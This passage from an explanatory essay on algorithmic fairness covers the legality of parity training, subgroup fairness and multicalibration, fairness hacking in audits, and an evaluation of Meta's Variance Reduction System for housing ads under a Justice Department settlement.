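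Ho and Xiang doubt that blind training solves the legal problem. It can amount to treating groups differently even though it looks neutral, and a court that requires the least intrusive effective method might object to one that is needlessly inaccurate. Their example is a technology company that scores applicants on how many optional computer science courses they took. If minority students avoided those courses because they felt unwelcome, the number they took is a poor guide to how well they would do the job. A blind model rejects good candidates because it can't give the courses less weight for those applicants, as a model that uses group membership can.

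Other scholars are more hopeful about blind training. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) cites Pauline Kim's argument that using group membership in training but not in decisions may be lawful. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) notes that disparate treatment depends on someone's intent, so whether a model receives a particular column of data does not determine whether disparate treatment occurred. By the same reasoning, a designer who leaves out sex but trains a model to favour women still has a purpose that a court could examine. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that parity-trained networks are likely to be unlawful in many settings, because they behave like models that openly use different cut-offs for different groups.

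As an alternative, Ho and Xiang looked to government contracting, where courts had allowed explicit racial preferences if a public body had strong evidence of discrimination that it had played a part in. The size of the correction would have to match the harm. If Michigan could show that its preference for alumni's children had cost minority applicants 20 points on average, that might have justified the 20-point bonus. This would give designers a principled way to choose a threshold, but it would not help people harmed by discrimination that nobody can trace to the institution making the decision.

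Ho and Xiang warned that the law was unstable, and it has since become less favourable to their position. *SFFA*, the end of the DBE programme's racial presumptions and the ruling against Houston's programme have reduced the scope for explicit racial preferences. The argument for correcting an institution's own proven discrimination survives, but fewer programmes now rely on it. Blind training has become legally riskier too, because the Justice Department's 2025 guidance also covers neutral criteria adopted to favour a group.

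Private companies have more freedom because the constitutional rule in *SFFA* does not apply to them directly. But *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) accepts that training a model to equalise selection rates may still raise legal concerns. It recommends that companies look for alternative models that work about as well with less disparity. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, describes some lenders that build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1 or 2 per cent of the best performance. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes a simpler procedure, which retrains the same kind of model 100 times with small random changes and keeps the one with the least disparity.

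Random retraining is less likely to produce a bonus for long hair, because the individual models aren't trained towards parity. But if the lender searches through thousands of models with different features, one may happen to favour long-haired applicants. That model may have the smallest gap between women and men, and the lender would choose it for that reason.

### Closing a gap without asking why it exists

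Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that the problem starts before anyone chooses a training method. They borrow the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and judge the actual one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from a particular injustice, ask what caused it, and work out who should do what about it. Parity training is a small version of the ideal approach, in which designers assume that selection rates would be equal in a fair world and adjust the model until its rates are equal.

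In the admissions experiment, research interests were among the features correlated with sex. Fazelpour and Lipton explain that the algorithm favoured applicants in fields that women had often chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. As a result, women in the most male-dominated fields did worst. If applicants learned of this, women would have a reason to avoid those fields, and the imbalance would grow.

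A parity measure can also fail to detect injustice. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner without reading the files treats all groups equally but wrongs many prisoners. Companies can present a good score as proof that a system is fair. Fazelpour and Lipton cite Pymetrics, a hiring company that used demographic parity to describe its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". A company could make a similar claim about the hair-length classifier.

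Much of this criticism also applies to separate thresholds. They would have kept the women in machine learning in their proper order, but would not have shown why so few women applied in that field or whether the university was responsible. The non-ideal approach involves asking those questions, but it provides no formula for answering them, and finding the causes of a gap may take years. Meanwhile, the university still has to decide whom to admit, and separate thresholds at least let it see which standard it is applying to whom.

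## Classifiers that are fair to each group and unfair to subgroups

Blind training and separate thresholds both balance results between groups that a designer has named, usually one attribute at a time. A classifier that balances results by race and by sex can still reject every Black woman. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women.

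| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The totals are all 50 per cent, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex. If the true outcome is unrelated to either attribute, the classifier's error rates are also equal across races and across sexes. When a classifier is fair to each group but unfair to subgroups, Kearns and colleagues call it fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. They note that it can happen unintentionally.

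A less extreme case could arise in training. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each subgroup and wants equal acceptance rates by race and by sex without changing how many it accepts in total.

| Applicants accepted | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any constraint | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| One way to reach parity | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Another way | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |

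Both solutions accept 40 per cent of each race and 40 per cent of each sex. Under the second, Black women gain nothing from an objective that names both women and Black people. An optimiser will choose the second solution if it is more accurate.

### A condition that covers subgroups

The obvious repair is to require parity for subgroups as well. Kearns and colleagues start with a collection of subgroups $\mathcal{G}$. For each subgroup $g$, $\alpha(g)$ is its share of the population and $\beta(g)$ is the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The classifier is fair to the collection if

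$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \leq \gamma \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount of unfairness the designer will tolerate. In their example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 50 points too low, so the product is 0.125. A second version of the condition compares false positive rates, and there $\alpha$ counts only the members whose true outcome is negative.

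Multiplying by size makes the condition weak for small subgroups. With $\gamma=0.01$, a subgroup that makes up a quarter of the population can be at most 4 points from the overall rate, but a subgroup that makes up a tenth can be 10 points away. If the overall acceptance rate is 50 per cent, the classifier can reject every member of any subgroup that makes up at most 2 per cent of the population. Telangana's most backward castes, at 3.3 per cent of the state's Scheduled Caste population, could be accepted at a rate 30 points below the overall rate.

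Kearns and colleagues justify the weighting by pointing out that nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. But the weighting permits larger gaps than this requires. When a subgroup is a quarter of the size, the permitted gap becomes four times as large, while the margin of error only doubles. In a dataset of 10,000 people, a 2 per cent subgroup has 200 members, and the margin of error on its acceptance rate is about 7 points. The condition allows a classifier to reject all 200, even though the data would easily reveal this. A designer worried about small groups could instead tie the permitted gap to the margin of error.

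Requiring parity for every conceivable subgroup is unreasonable, because the people a classifier rejects are a subgroup with an acceptance rate of zero. Only a rule that gave everyone the same chance of acceptance would meet the requirement. Requiring equal error rates has the same problem, because the people a classifier gets wrong are a subgroup with an error rate of 100%.

Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the collection to subgroups that a simple rule can describe using protected attributes, such as "Black women over 60". The rules must have bounded VC dimension, which limits how many ways they can divide a set of people. The data needed then grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups can grow exponentially. This guarantee applies to the size-weighted gap, so it too offers little to small subgroups.

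### The learner and the auditor

To train a classifier under this condition, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, a learner that wants accuracy and an auditor that looks for unfairness. The version they tested works roughly like this:

1. The learner trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap.
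3. If that gap is larger than $\gamma$, the auditor adds a penalty for it to the learner's objective.
4. The learner trains a new classifier that minimises its errors plus the penalties from all the rounds so far.
5. The auditor examines the average behaviour of all the learner's classifiers, and the game returns to step 3 with the worst subgroup it finds.

In the employer's case, the auditor might pick out Black women, whose rate is 20 points below average. The learner would raise their rate, perhaps by too much, and the auditor might then find that white women's rate was now below average. If both players always find their best move, the game settles on the most accurate system that meets the condition.

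That system is a mixture of classifiers that picks one at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. Levelling down is also possible, because a classifier that rejects everybody satisfies every subgroup constraint, and only the learner's accuracy objective discourages that solution.

The learner can use protected attributes when it makes decisions, so the method carries the same legal risks as separate thresholds. Without those attributes, it would have to infer subgroup membership from proxies such as hair length, and a subgroup like Black women may be harder to identify this way than women in general.

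### Why auditing is hard

With ten yes-or-no attributes, the auditor's task is nearly simple checking, but it grows quickly as attributes are added. A rule can require each attribute, exclude it or ignore it, so ten attributes give about 59,000 combinations and 18 give 387 million. Rules that use weighted sums of attributes allow far more.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to finding a simple rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance. If a classifier treats a subgroup unusually badly, knowing who belongs to that subgroup helps to predict its decisions. In their example, someone who guesses "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a blind guess. Computer scientists call finding such a rule weak agnostic learning, "agnostic" because no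 rule of the chosen kind need fit the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find such a rule, or the subgroup it describes, even when rules only join attributes with "and".

In practice, auditors search for badly treated subgroups using approximate methods that work well for ordinary prediction, such as regression. Finding such a subgroup proves that there is a gap in the data, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

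### The Communities and Crime experiment

Kearns and colleagues tested the game on records of 1,994 American communities. The learner used 122 features to predict which communities were in the top 30 per cent for violent crime. The auditor used 18 attributes, mostly about race, and looked for subgroups of communities that the learner wrongly labelled high-crime unusually often or rarely.

Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The game produced a range of models, from one with 12 per cent error and unfairness of 0.025 to one with 21 per cent error and no unfairness that the auditor could find. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

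The models in between are more appealing. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) report that raising the error from 12 to 16 per cent cut unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a subgroup whose low-crime members are a tenth of all communities, this cuts the gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

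They also checked whether the auditor was missing any unfairness. With only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, they could measure 400 subgroups directly. At first, 61 per cent of these had unfairness above 0.02, and mostly white communities had the higher false positive rates. By the seventh round the learner had overcorrected, and mostly Black communities had the higher rates. After 1,301 rounds no subgroup was above 0.0028. This is reassuring about the auditor, though two attributes are much easier to search than 18.

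On three of the four datasets, training for parity on one attribute at a time left clearly more subgroup unfairness than the game did. On the fourth, a dataset of law students, single-attribute parity was nearly enough. On income data, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds, but it still produced some useful models.

These results are evidence that gerrymandering happens in ordinary training and that designers can reduce it with a moderate loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence about how the models would treat new cases, because Kearns and colleagues measured fairness on the same data they used for training. The crime data describe communities rather than individuals, so parity between communities with different racial mixes does not guarantee parity between their residents.

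### Multicalibration

Calibration has a similar weakness. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 people from a poor district. Of these, 800 each have a 20 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and 200 each have a 90 per cent chance. If the lender gives everyone a score of 34 per cent, the score is calibrated for the district, because on average 34 per cent will repay. But if the lender approves only people who score at least 50 per cent, none of the 200 good borrowers gets a loan.

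Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, address this with multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately right within every subgroup in a large collection:

$$\left|\,E[Y \mid R=r,\ g(x)=1] - r\,\right| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and score } r$$

If a rule in the collection can pick out the 200 good borrowers, for instance by their steady jobs, the lender can no longer score them at 34 per cent. The subgroups don't have to involve race or sex. The training procedure repeatedly looks for a subgroup whose scores are too high or too low and corrects those scores. Finding these subgroups is again as hard as weak agnostic learning, and the guarantee covers only subgroups above a minimum size.

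Unlike subgroup parity, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their procedure can turn any predictor into a multicalibrated one that is at least as accurate. Multicalibration suits a lender who wants to stop overlooking good borrowers, but it allows very different acceptance rates if subgroups differ in $Y$. Like ordinary calibration, it does not correct a poorly chosen $Y$, such as hospital spending used as a measure of illness.

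### Choosing the test until the model passes

A company can also look for a fairness test that its classifier passes, without changing the classifier. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. The company can choose which groups to report or which fairness measure to use.

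For their demonstration, they trained a model on an American survey of medical spending to predict how much care people would use. They compared results across 134 two-valued attributes, using 12 measures for some of them. For race, eight measures pointed to bias against Black people and four to bias against white people, so an engineer could support either conclusion by reporting only one measure. The next table shows three of the gaps by race, in percentage points. Equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly identifies people with a positive outcome in each group.

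| Measure | Gap | 95% interval for race alone | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

The correction is a standard defence against p-hacking. Someone who tests 134 attributes will probably find a few large gaps by chance, so each gap has to meet a stricter threshold for significance. All three gaps are significant when race is tested alone, but only the gap in selection rates remains significant after the correction.

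The correction helps protect a company from false accusations, but it can also help hide a real gap. A company that doesn't want to find gaps could add 133 irrelevant attributes to its audit and report that two of the three racial gaps might be due to chance. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes and the measure in advance and giving reasons for both. Their advice matters more here than the correction, because an auditor who commits to a short list has less to correct for.

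Disagreement over measures can be honest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, gave medium or high scores to Black defendants more often than to white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both races. Meding and Hagendorff use the dispute to illustrate the problem but do not accuse either side of hacking.

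Developers can get a similar result by searching through models or samples of data. Black, Gillis and Hall (*D-Hacking*, 2024) trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage data, all designed to reduce the gap in selection rates between women and men. They repeated this with ten random train-test splits.

| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the division that most favoured logistic regression |
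|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average, by a factor of about two, yet on one division it looked like the fairest. A lender who reported only that division could present the least fair model as the fairest. A lender who builds thousands of models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap could do the same by accident.

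Black and colleagues recommend testing fairness on many divisions of the data, reporting confidence intervals, committing to a procedure in advance and recording every analysis. They also suggest that regulators test models on a population that developers have not seen, and change that population regularly so that developers can't learn to fit it. Testing on repeated divisions of old data is not enough if future applicants differ from past ones. When the researchers trained a logistic regression model on data from one county in the Boston area and applied it to a more rural part of the region, the gap rose from 8.7 to 30.6 per cent.

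*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* illustrates this with an absurd rule that a developer could write for two datasets, accepting exactly those people in the first who turned out well and everyone in the second. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but is useless for new applicants. The paper concludes that courts should ask how a model is likely to perform in future, which takes some judgement about whether the model is reasonable. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes multiverse analysis as a defence against fairness hacking. This means evaluating a system under many combinations of design choices, so that readers can see how much the fairness result depends on them.

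### Subgroups that are too small or missing from the data

Even an honest auditor may find too few people in a subgroup to test it for unfairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how high a subgroup's rejection rate must be, given its size, for the disparity to be statistically significant. In very small subgroups, no rate is high enough. As an illustration, the table uses a simple binomial test to show the smallest subgroup in which rejecting every member would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

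| Overall rejection rate | One subgroup chosen in advance | Worst of 1,000 subgroups, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 people | 15 people |
| 80% | 14 people | 45 people |
| 90% | 29 people | 94 people |

If a university rejects 90 per cent of its applicants, including all 90 from one subgroup, an auditor who has searched 1,000 subgroups cannot rule out chance as the explanation. Most real disparities are smaller and would take far more data to detect.

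Recent methods handle this in different ways, each with a drawback. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) enforces fairness only on the broad groups and on "active" subgroups, those with enough members. This is statistically sensible, but small subgroups get no protection of their own. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes sparse data as a weakness of the condition Kearns and colleagues proposed, and presents an alternative measure that needs fewer records. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tests a training method that accounts for statistical significance. One test had an average of 20 training examples per subgroup, about five of them positive. With five positive cases, changing the decision on one of them moves the rate of correct acceptances by 20 percentage points.

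Another approach pulls noisy estimates towards the average. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, do this when they compare how stable a model's explanations are across subgroups such as Black women. For a subgroup with $n$ members, the adjusted estimate is

$$\frac{n}{n+\lambda} \times \text{subgroup's figure} + \frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda} \times \text{average}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Applied to acceptance rates with $\lambda=20$, the formula would turn a rate of zero among five people into 40 per cent if the average was 50. That prevents false alarms, but it would also make five unjust rejections look like a small shortfall. Popoola and Sheppard partly offset this by giving extra weight to comparisons that involve the worst-off subgroups. For a subgroup of five, an institution would learn more by reading the five files.

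No statistical method helps a subgroup that is missing from the data. The auditor in the learner's game searches only the protected attributes it receives, so an audit by race and sex could not find that a college neglects one caste or people with a particular disability. Some subgroups also depend on circumstances that nobody thinks of as protected. *CIFA* (2026) audits face-analysis models by combining demographic attributes with the image's visual conditions, because some disparities appear only when the two are combined.

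Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, survey 20 fairness measures and find that most are even narrower, handling only one sensitive attribute, often with just two values. They argue that mathematical correctness is not enough and that social considerations must also shape the measures.

Somebody has to list the protected attributes, and what they leave out can matter a great deal. Kearns and colleagues mention Facebook's hate-speech rules as ProPublica described them in 2017. The rules protected a group if every attribute that defined it was on a list, which included race, sex and religion but not age. They therefore protected Black women but not Black children.

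Letting the operator list the subgroups to test after seeing the results invites fairness hacking, but a list fixed in advance can miss the subgroup that is doing worst. An auditor can avoid much of this conflict by splitting the data in half. The auditor searches the first half for disparities across every recorded attribute, then uses the second half to test the few subgroups the search found, along with those the objective names. An unexpected subgroup can then join the list without having to meet the stricter statistical standard that applies when it is picked as the worst of 1,000. People who might belong to such subgroups should have a say in which attributes the institution records, since they may notice a pattern of rejections before it shows in the data, and they bear the risk if sensitive records leak.

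## Meta's housing advertisements: a fairness target set by a legal settlement

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed with the US Justice Department to change how it chooses who sees housing advertisements. The settlement led to numerical fairness targets for sex and race, and an outside firm checked Meta's results every four months. Researchers later tested the system by buying their own advertisements. Few companies have been legally required to give an optimiser a group-targeted objective, and even fewer have had outsiders measure the results.

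### The complaint and the settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids housing discrimination by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Part of the complaint concerned the choices Meta offered advertisers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads* describes menus for selecting users by traits such as race and gender, and a map tool for drawing a red line around an area to include or exclude the people in it. The complaint also covered Lookalike Audience, a tool that found users who resembled a group the advertiser had selected. RISMedia's *DOJ Reaches Settlement With Facebook Parent Over Alleged Fair Housing Violation* (2022) reports the department's allegation that the tool's algorithm could take race, religion and sex into account.

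The department also objected to Meta's delivery algorithm, which selects who sees an advertisement from the audience the advertiser has chosen. The algorithm can skew that selection even when the advertiser targets everyone.

A court approved the settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. According to the Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the company also stopped using the successor to Lookalike Audience for housing and agreed not to give housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics. To correct the delivery algorithm, Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), though whether it has eliminated the algorithm's bias depends on how the bias is measured. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica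 that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

### How the system adjusts bids

Whenever Meta has room to show a user an advertisement, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a landlord bids the same amount for everyone, but Meta predicts that women are twice as likely as men to click. The landlord will win more auctions to show the ad to women without having targeted by sex.

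VRS counteracts this by changing the bid. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the process, which works roughly like this:

1. Meta samples about 6,000 people from the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days.
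2. It adds up all the advertisements those people saw in that time and calculates each group's share. This is the eligible ratio, $E_g$.
3. Once the landlord's advertisement is running, Meta calculates each group's share of its impressions, meaning the times Meta has shown it. This is the delivery ratio, $D_g$.
4. A machine-learning model raises or lowers the landlord's bid for each user to bring the two ratios closer together.

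The settlement calls the remaining distance "variance", although it isn't the variance that statisticians use:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

If men's eligible ratio is 50 per cent and they receive 40 per cent of the impressions, $V$ is 10 per cent, because Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men. Meta calculates $V$ separately for sex and for race.

The eligible ratio is based on the number of advertisements seen, so heavy users count for more than light users. If an audience is half men and half women, but the men see twice as many advertisements as the women, the men's eligible ratio is two-thirds. Meta would then score perfectly if men received two-thirds of the impressions of an advertisement for a flat.

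The model that adjusts bids does not receive a user's sex or race. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, so it can favour the under-served group only through other features, much as the blind hiring classifier used hair length. Women whose online behaviour resembles men's may therefore gain little from the adjustment.

### The targets and the reported results

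In January 2023 Meta and the Department of Justice agreed on targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance stays within 10 per cent or 5 per cent. The department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* explains that Meta had to meet the targets in stages. For race at the 10 per cent limit, for example, the target for advertisements with at least 300 impressions rose from 69.7 to 80.1 per cent during 2023.

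Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, checked the figures with the department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024.

| Coverage | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
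| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. The final targets applied for the rest of the settlement's term, which was due to end on 27 June 2026.

Guidehouse calculated the same percentages as Meta, using totals that Meta had supplied. The match is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly but weaker evidence that the totals were right, because, as Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no advertisements of its own.

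The reviewer tested Meta's method on ten million invented users. Meta adds random noise to its counts by race to protect privacy. When it processed the same data 30 times, the variance of one advertisement ranged from 3.12 to 14.07 per cent, so chance alone could make that advertisement pass the stricter limit or fail the looser one. Across all the advertisements, the errors mostly cancelled out, changing coverage by about half a percentage point.

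The limits are also loose for small groups. People who were not white, Black or Hispanic made up 8.7 per cent of the invented users, whom Guidehouse modelled partly on a survey of Meta's real users. If an audience had the same make-up, Meta could show an advertisement for a flat to none of these people and share their impressions among the other groups, and the variance would be 8.7 per cent, within the 10 per cent limit. Kearns and colleagues' subgroup condition has the same weakness because it weights groups by size.

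### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Users can report their sex on their profiles, but Meta does not keep a record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common the user's surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of their postal area. Unlike Brazil's panels, which look at the candidate, BISG uses only the surname and postal area.

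If $s$ is the surname and $g$ is the area, the probability that a user belongs to race $r$ is

$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(r \mid g)/P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(r' \mid g)/P(r')}$$

This assumes that, within each race, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. In an invented country that is 20 per cent Black and 80 per cent white, suppose 40 per cent of the people with a certain surname are Black, and one of them lives in an area that is half Black and half white. The two terms are $0.4 \times 0.5/0.2 = 1$ for Black and $0.6 \times 0.5/0.8 = 0.375$ for white, so the probability that this person is Black is $1/1.375$, or about 73 per cent. Meta assigns a race when the probability passes 50 per cent, so it counts this person as Black.

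If the same person moves to an area that is 10 per cent Black, the probability falls to 23 per cent and Meta counts them as white. BISG therefore tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas, and those may be the people a landlord's advertisement would reach if housing were less segregated.

A higher cut-off makes the labels more accurate but leaves more people without one. When Guidehouse tried a 60 per cent cut-off on the invented data, coverage for race rose from 78.6 to 80.5 per cent at the 10 per cent limit and fell from 54.1 to 52.2 per cent at the 5 per cent limit. The reviewer accepted a 50 per cent cut-off as normal practice.

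### When equality for estimated groups reaches the real ones

In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) asked whether enforcing fairness on stand-in groups makes a model fairer to the real ones. It often did in their tests, but they warned that success probably depends on the fairness measure and on how well the stand-in groups align with the real ones.

High accuracy isn't strictly necessary. Suppose $p_b$ is the share of Black users whom Meta estimates to be Black, and $p_w$ is the share of white users whom it estimates to be Black. If race makes no further difference to who sees an advertisement once you know the estimate, then

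$$\text{true gap} = (p_b - p_w) \times \text{gap between the estimated groups}$$

When the estimated gap is zero, the true gap is also zero, even if the estimates are poor. But the delivery algorithm has much more information than a surname and a postal area. If it can predict clicks from behaviour that differs by race, race may still make a difference among people with the same estimate. The next table shows how, using 1,000 Black and 1,000 white users who each see the advertisement at most once.

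| Estimated race | True race | Eligible users | Shown, if race makes no further difference | Shown, if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 700 | 350 | 320 |
| Black | White | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| White | Black | 300 | 150 | 90 |
| White | White | 900 | 450 | 510 |

In both columns, half of each estimated group sees the advertisement, so Meta would report perfect equality. But in the last column, 410 Black users see it, compared with 590 white users.

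*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) shows that, to prevent this, an estimate must be right on average among the people each possible model would select. This is sometimes possible even when individuals' race is hard to predict. In the example, 87.5 per cent of the users estimated to be Black are Black, as are 25 per cent of those estimated to be white. Those figures imply 500 Black recipients in the last column, but there are only 410. Meta could look for such a discrepancy by asking a sample of recipients their race.

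Errors in estimating race can also make a gap look smaller to an auditor. If 60 per cent of white users and 40 per cent of Black users saw the advertisement, regardless of their estimated race, the gap between the estimated groups would be 12.5 percentage points instead of 20, because each estimated group contains people of the other race. Imana and colleagues cite recent warnings about this problem and recommend algorithms that account for uncertainty about race.

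### Thirty-six pairs of advertisements

Imana and colleagues tested how VRS affects actual advertisements by running the same advertisement with it and without it. Advertisers must declare housing advertisements, so the researchers could not legitimately turn VRS off for a real one. Instead, they used six advertisements for other things (a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product) and turned VRS on for one copy of each by declaring it as housing. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of 20 dollars, and the copies averaged about 1,500 impressions.

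The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and sex, with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, but it does report their region, so for the tests on race they chose only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Six advertisements, each tested three times for race and three times for sex, made 36 pairs.

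VRS reduced variance as the settlement requires. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without VRS, and using it brought variance below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction, since 15 of the 18 pairs were already below 5 per cent without VRS. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratio, and they used the average delivery of the VRS copies, which probably makes VRS look somewhat better than it is. But the audiences that Meta matched to real accounts had almost the same make-up as that average.

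Meta had also volunteered to use VRS for employment and credit advertisements, but the results were much weaker. The audience for the hair advertisement was 60 to 65 per cent Black without VRS, 43 to 44 per cent Black when the researchers declared it as housing, and 55 to 60 per cent Black when they declared it as employment or credit. For employment and credit, variance was still above 10 per cent. These figures come from three repetitions of one advertisement, but they suggest that the legal target caused the larger reduction for housing.

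On average, the copies with VRS reached 9.82 per cent fewer people, and the price of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02 per cent. In four of the six pairs for the hair advertisement, the copy with VRS reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared (Black and white people, or women and men). In another pair, it reached many fewer people in one group without reaching correspondingly more in the other.

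These campaigns were small and short, and each copy faced different competing advertisers, so the percentages may not apply to a large property company. But the direction of the effect makes sense, because without VRS Meta would spend the landlord's budget where it expected the best return. VRS diverts some of that money to users who are harder to win, and Meta passes the cost on to the landlord.

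Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) had stressed that the independent reviewer verified VRS's compliance with the agreed standards. The experiments are consistent with that finding and mainly raise doubts about the standards themselves.

### What the settlement leaves out

The targets are based on impressions, not people. Imana and colleagues give the extreme case of an advertisement that Meta shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, the variance is zero. Impressions are a poor proxy for benefit, because a woman who has seen an advertisement for a flat 99 times gains nothing from seeing it again. The researchers would measure variance by the number of different people reached.

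The coverage targets also count every advertisement above the minimum size equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta may exceed the 10 per cent limit for race on 19 per cent of the larger advertisements, and it can choose which ones. Using about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024 as a guide to how sizes vary, the researchers calculated that exempting the largest 19 per cent would exempt 78.9 per cent of all impressions. Exempting advertisements at random would exempt about 19 per cent of impressions.

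The researchers do not show that Meta did this, and housing advertisements may vary less in size than political ones. The reviewer could easily check by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that pass with the sizes of those that fail. Separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns would remove the opportunity to do this.

### Splitting the budget

As an alternative, Imana and colleagues divided the 20 dollars into four campaigns of five dollars each, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared these with a single VRS campaign aimed at everyone, again in 36 experiments. In the great majority of them, splitting the budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

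It also protects Black women as a group, which VRS does not, because VRS measures race and sex separately. A landlord can also understand it, whereas Meta tells advertisers nothing about how VRS has changed their bids.

The comparison favours splitting because the researchers knew each voter's recorded race, while VRS relied on Meta's estimates. The settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on race, so in practice Meta would have to split the budget itself, using the same BISG estimates. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal impressions, and the number of campaigns grows quickly as you add attributes. The researchers present splitting as evidence that a fairer audience need not cost so much, not as a finished solution.

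Meta could also rely less on its own guesses about relevance. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users which economic opportunities they want to see and acting on their answers. Someone looking for a flat could then see advertisements for flats even if similar users rarely click on them.

### Is equality worth having if nobody gains?

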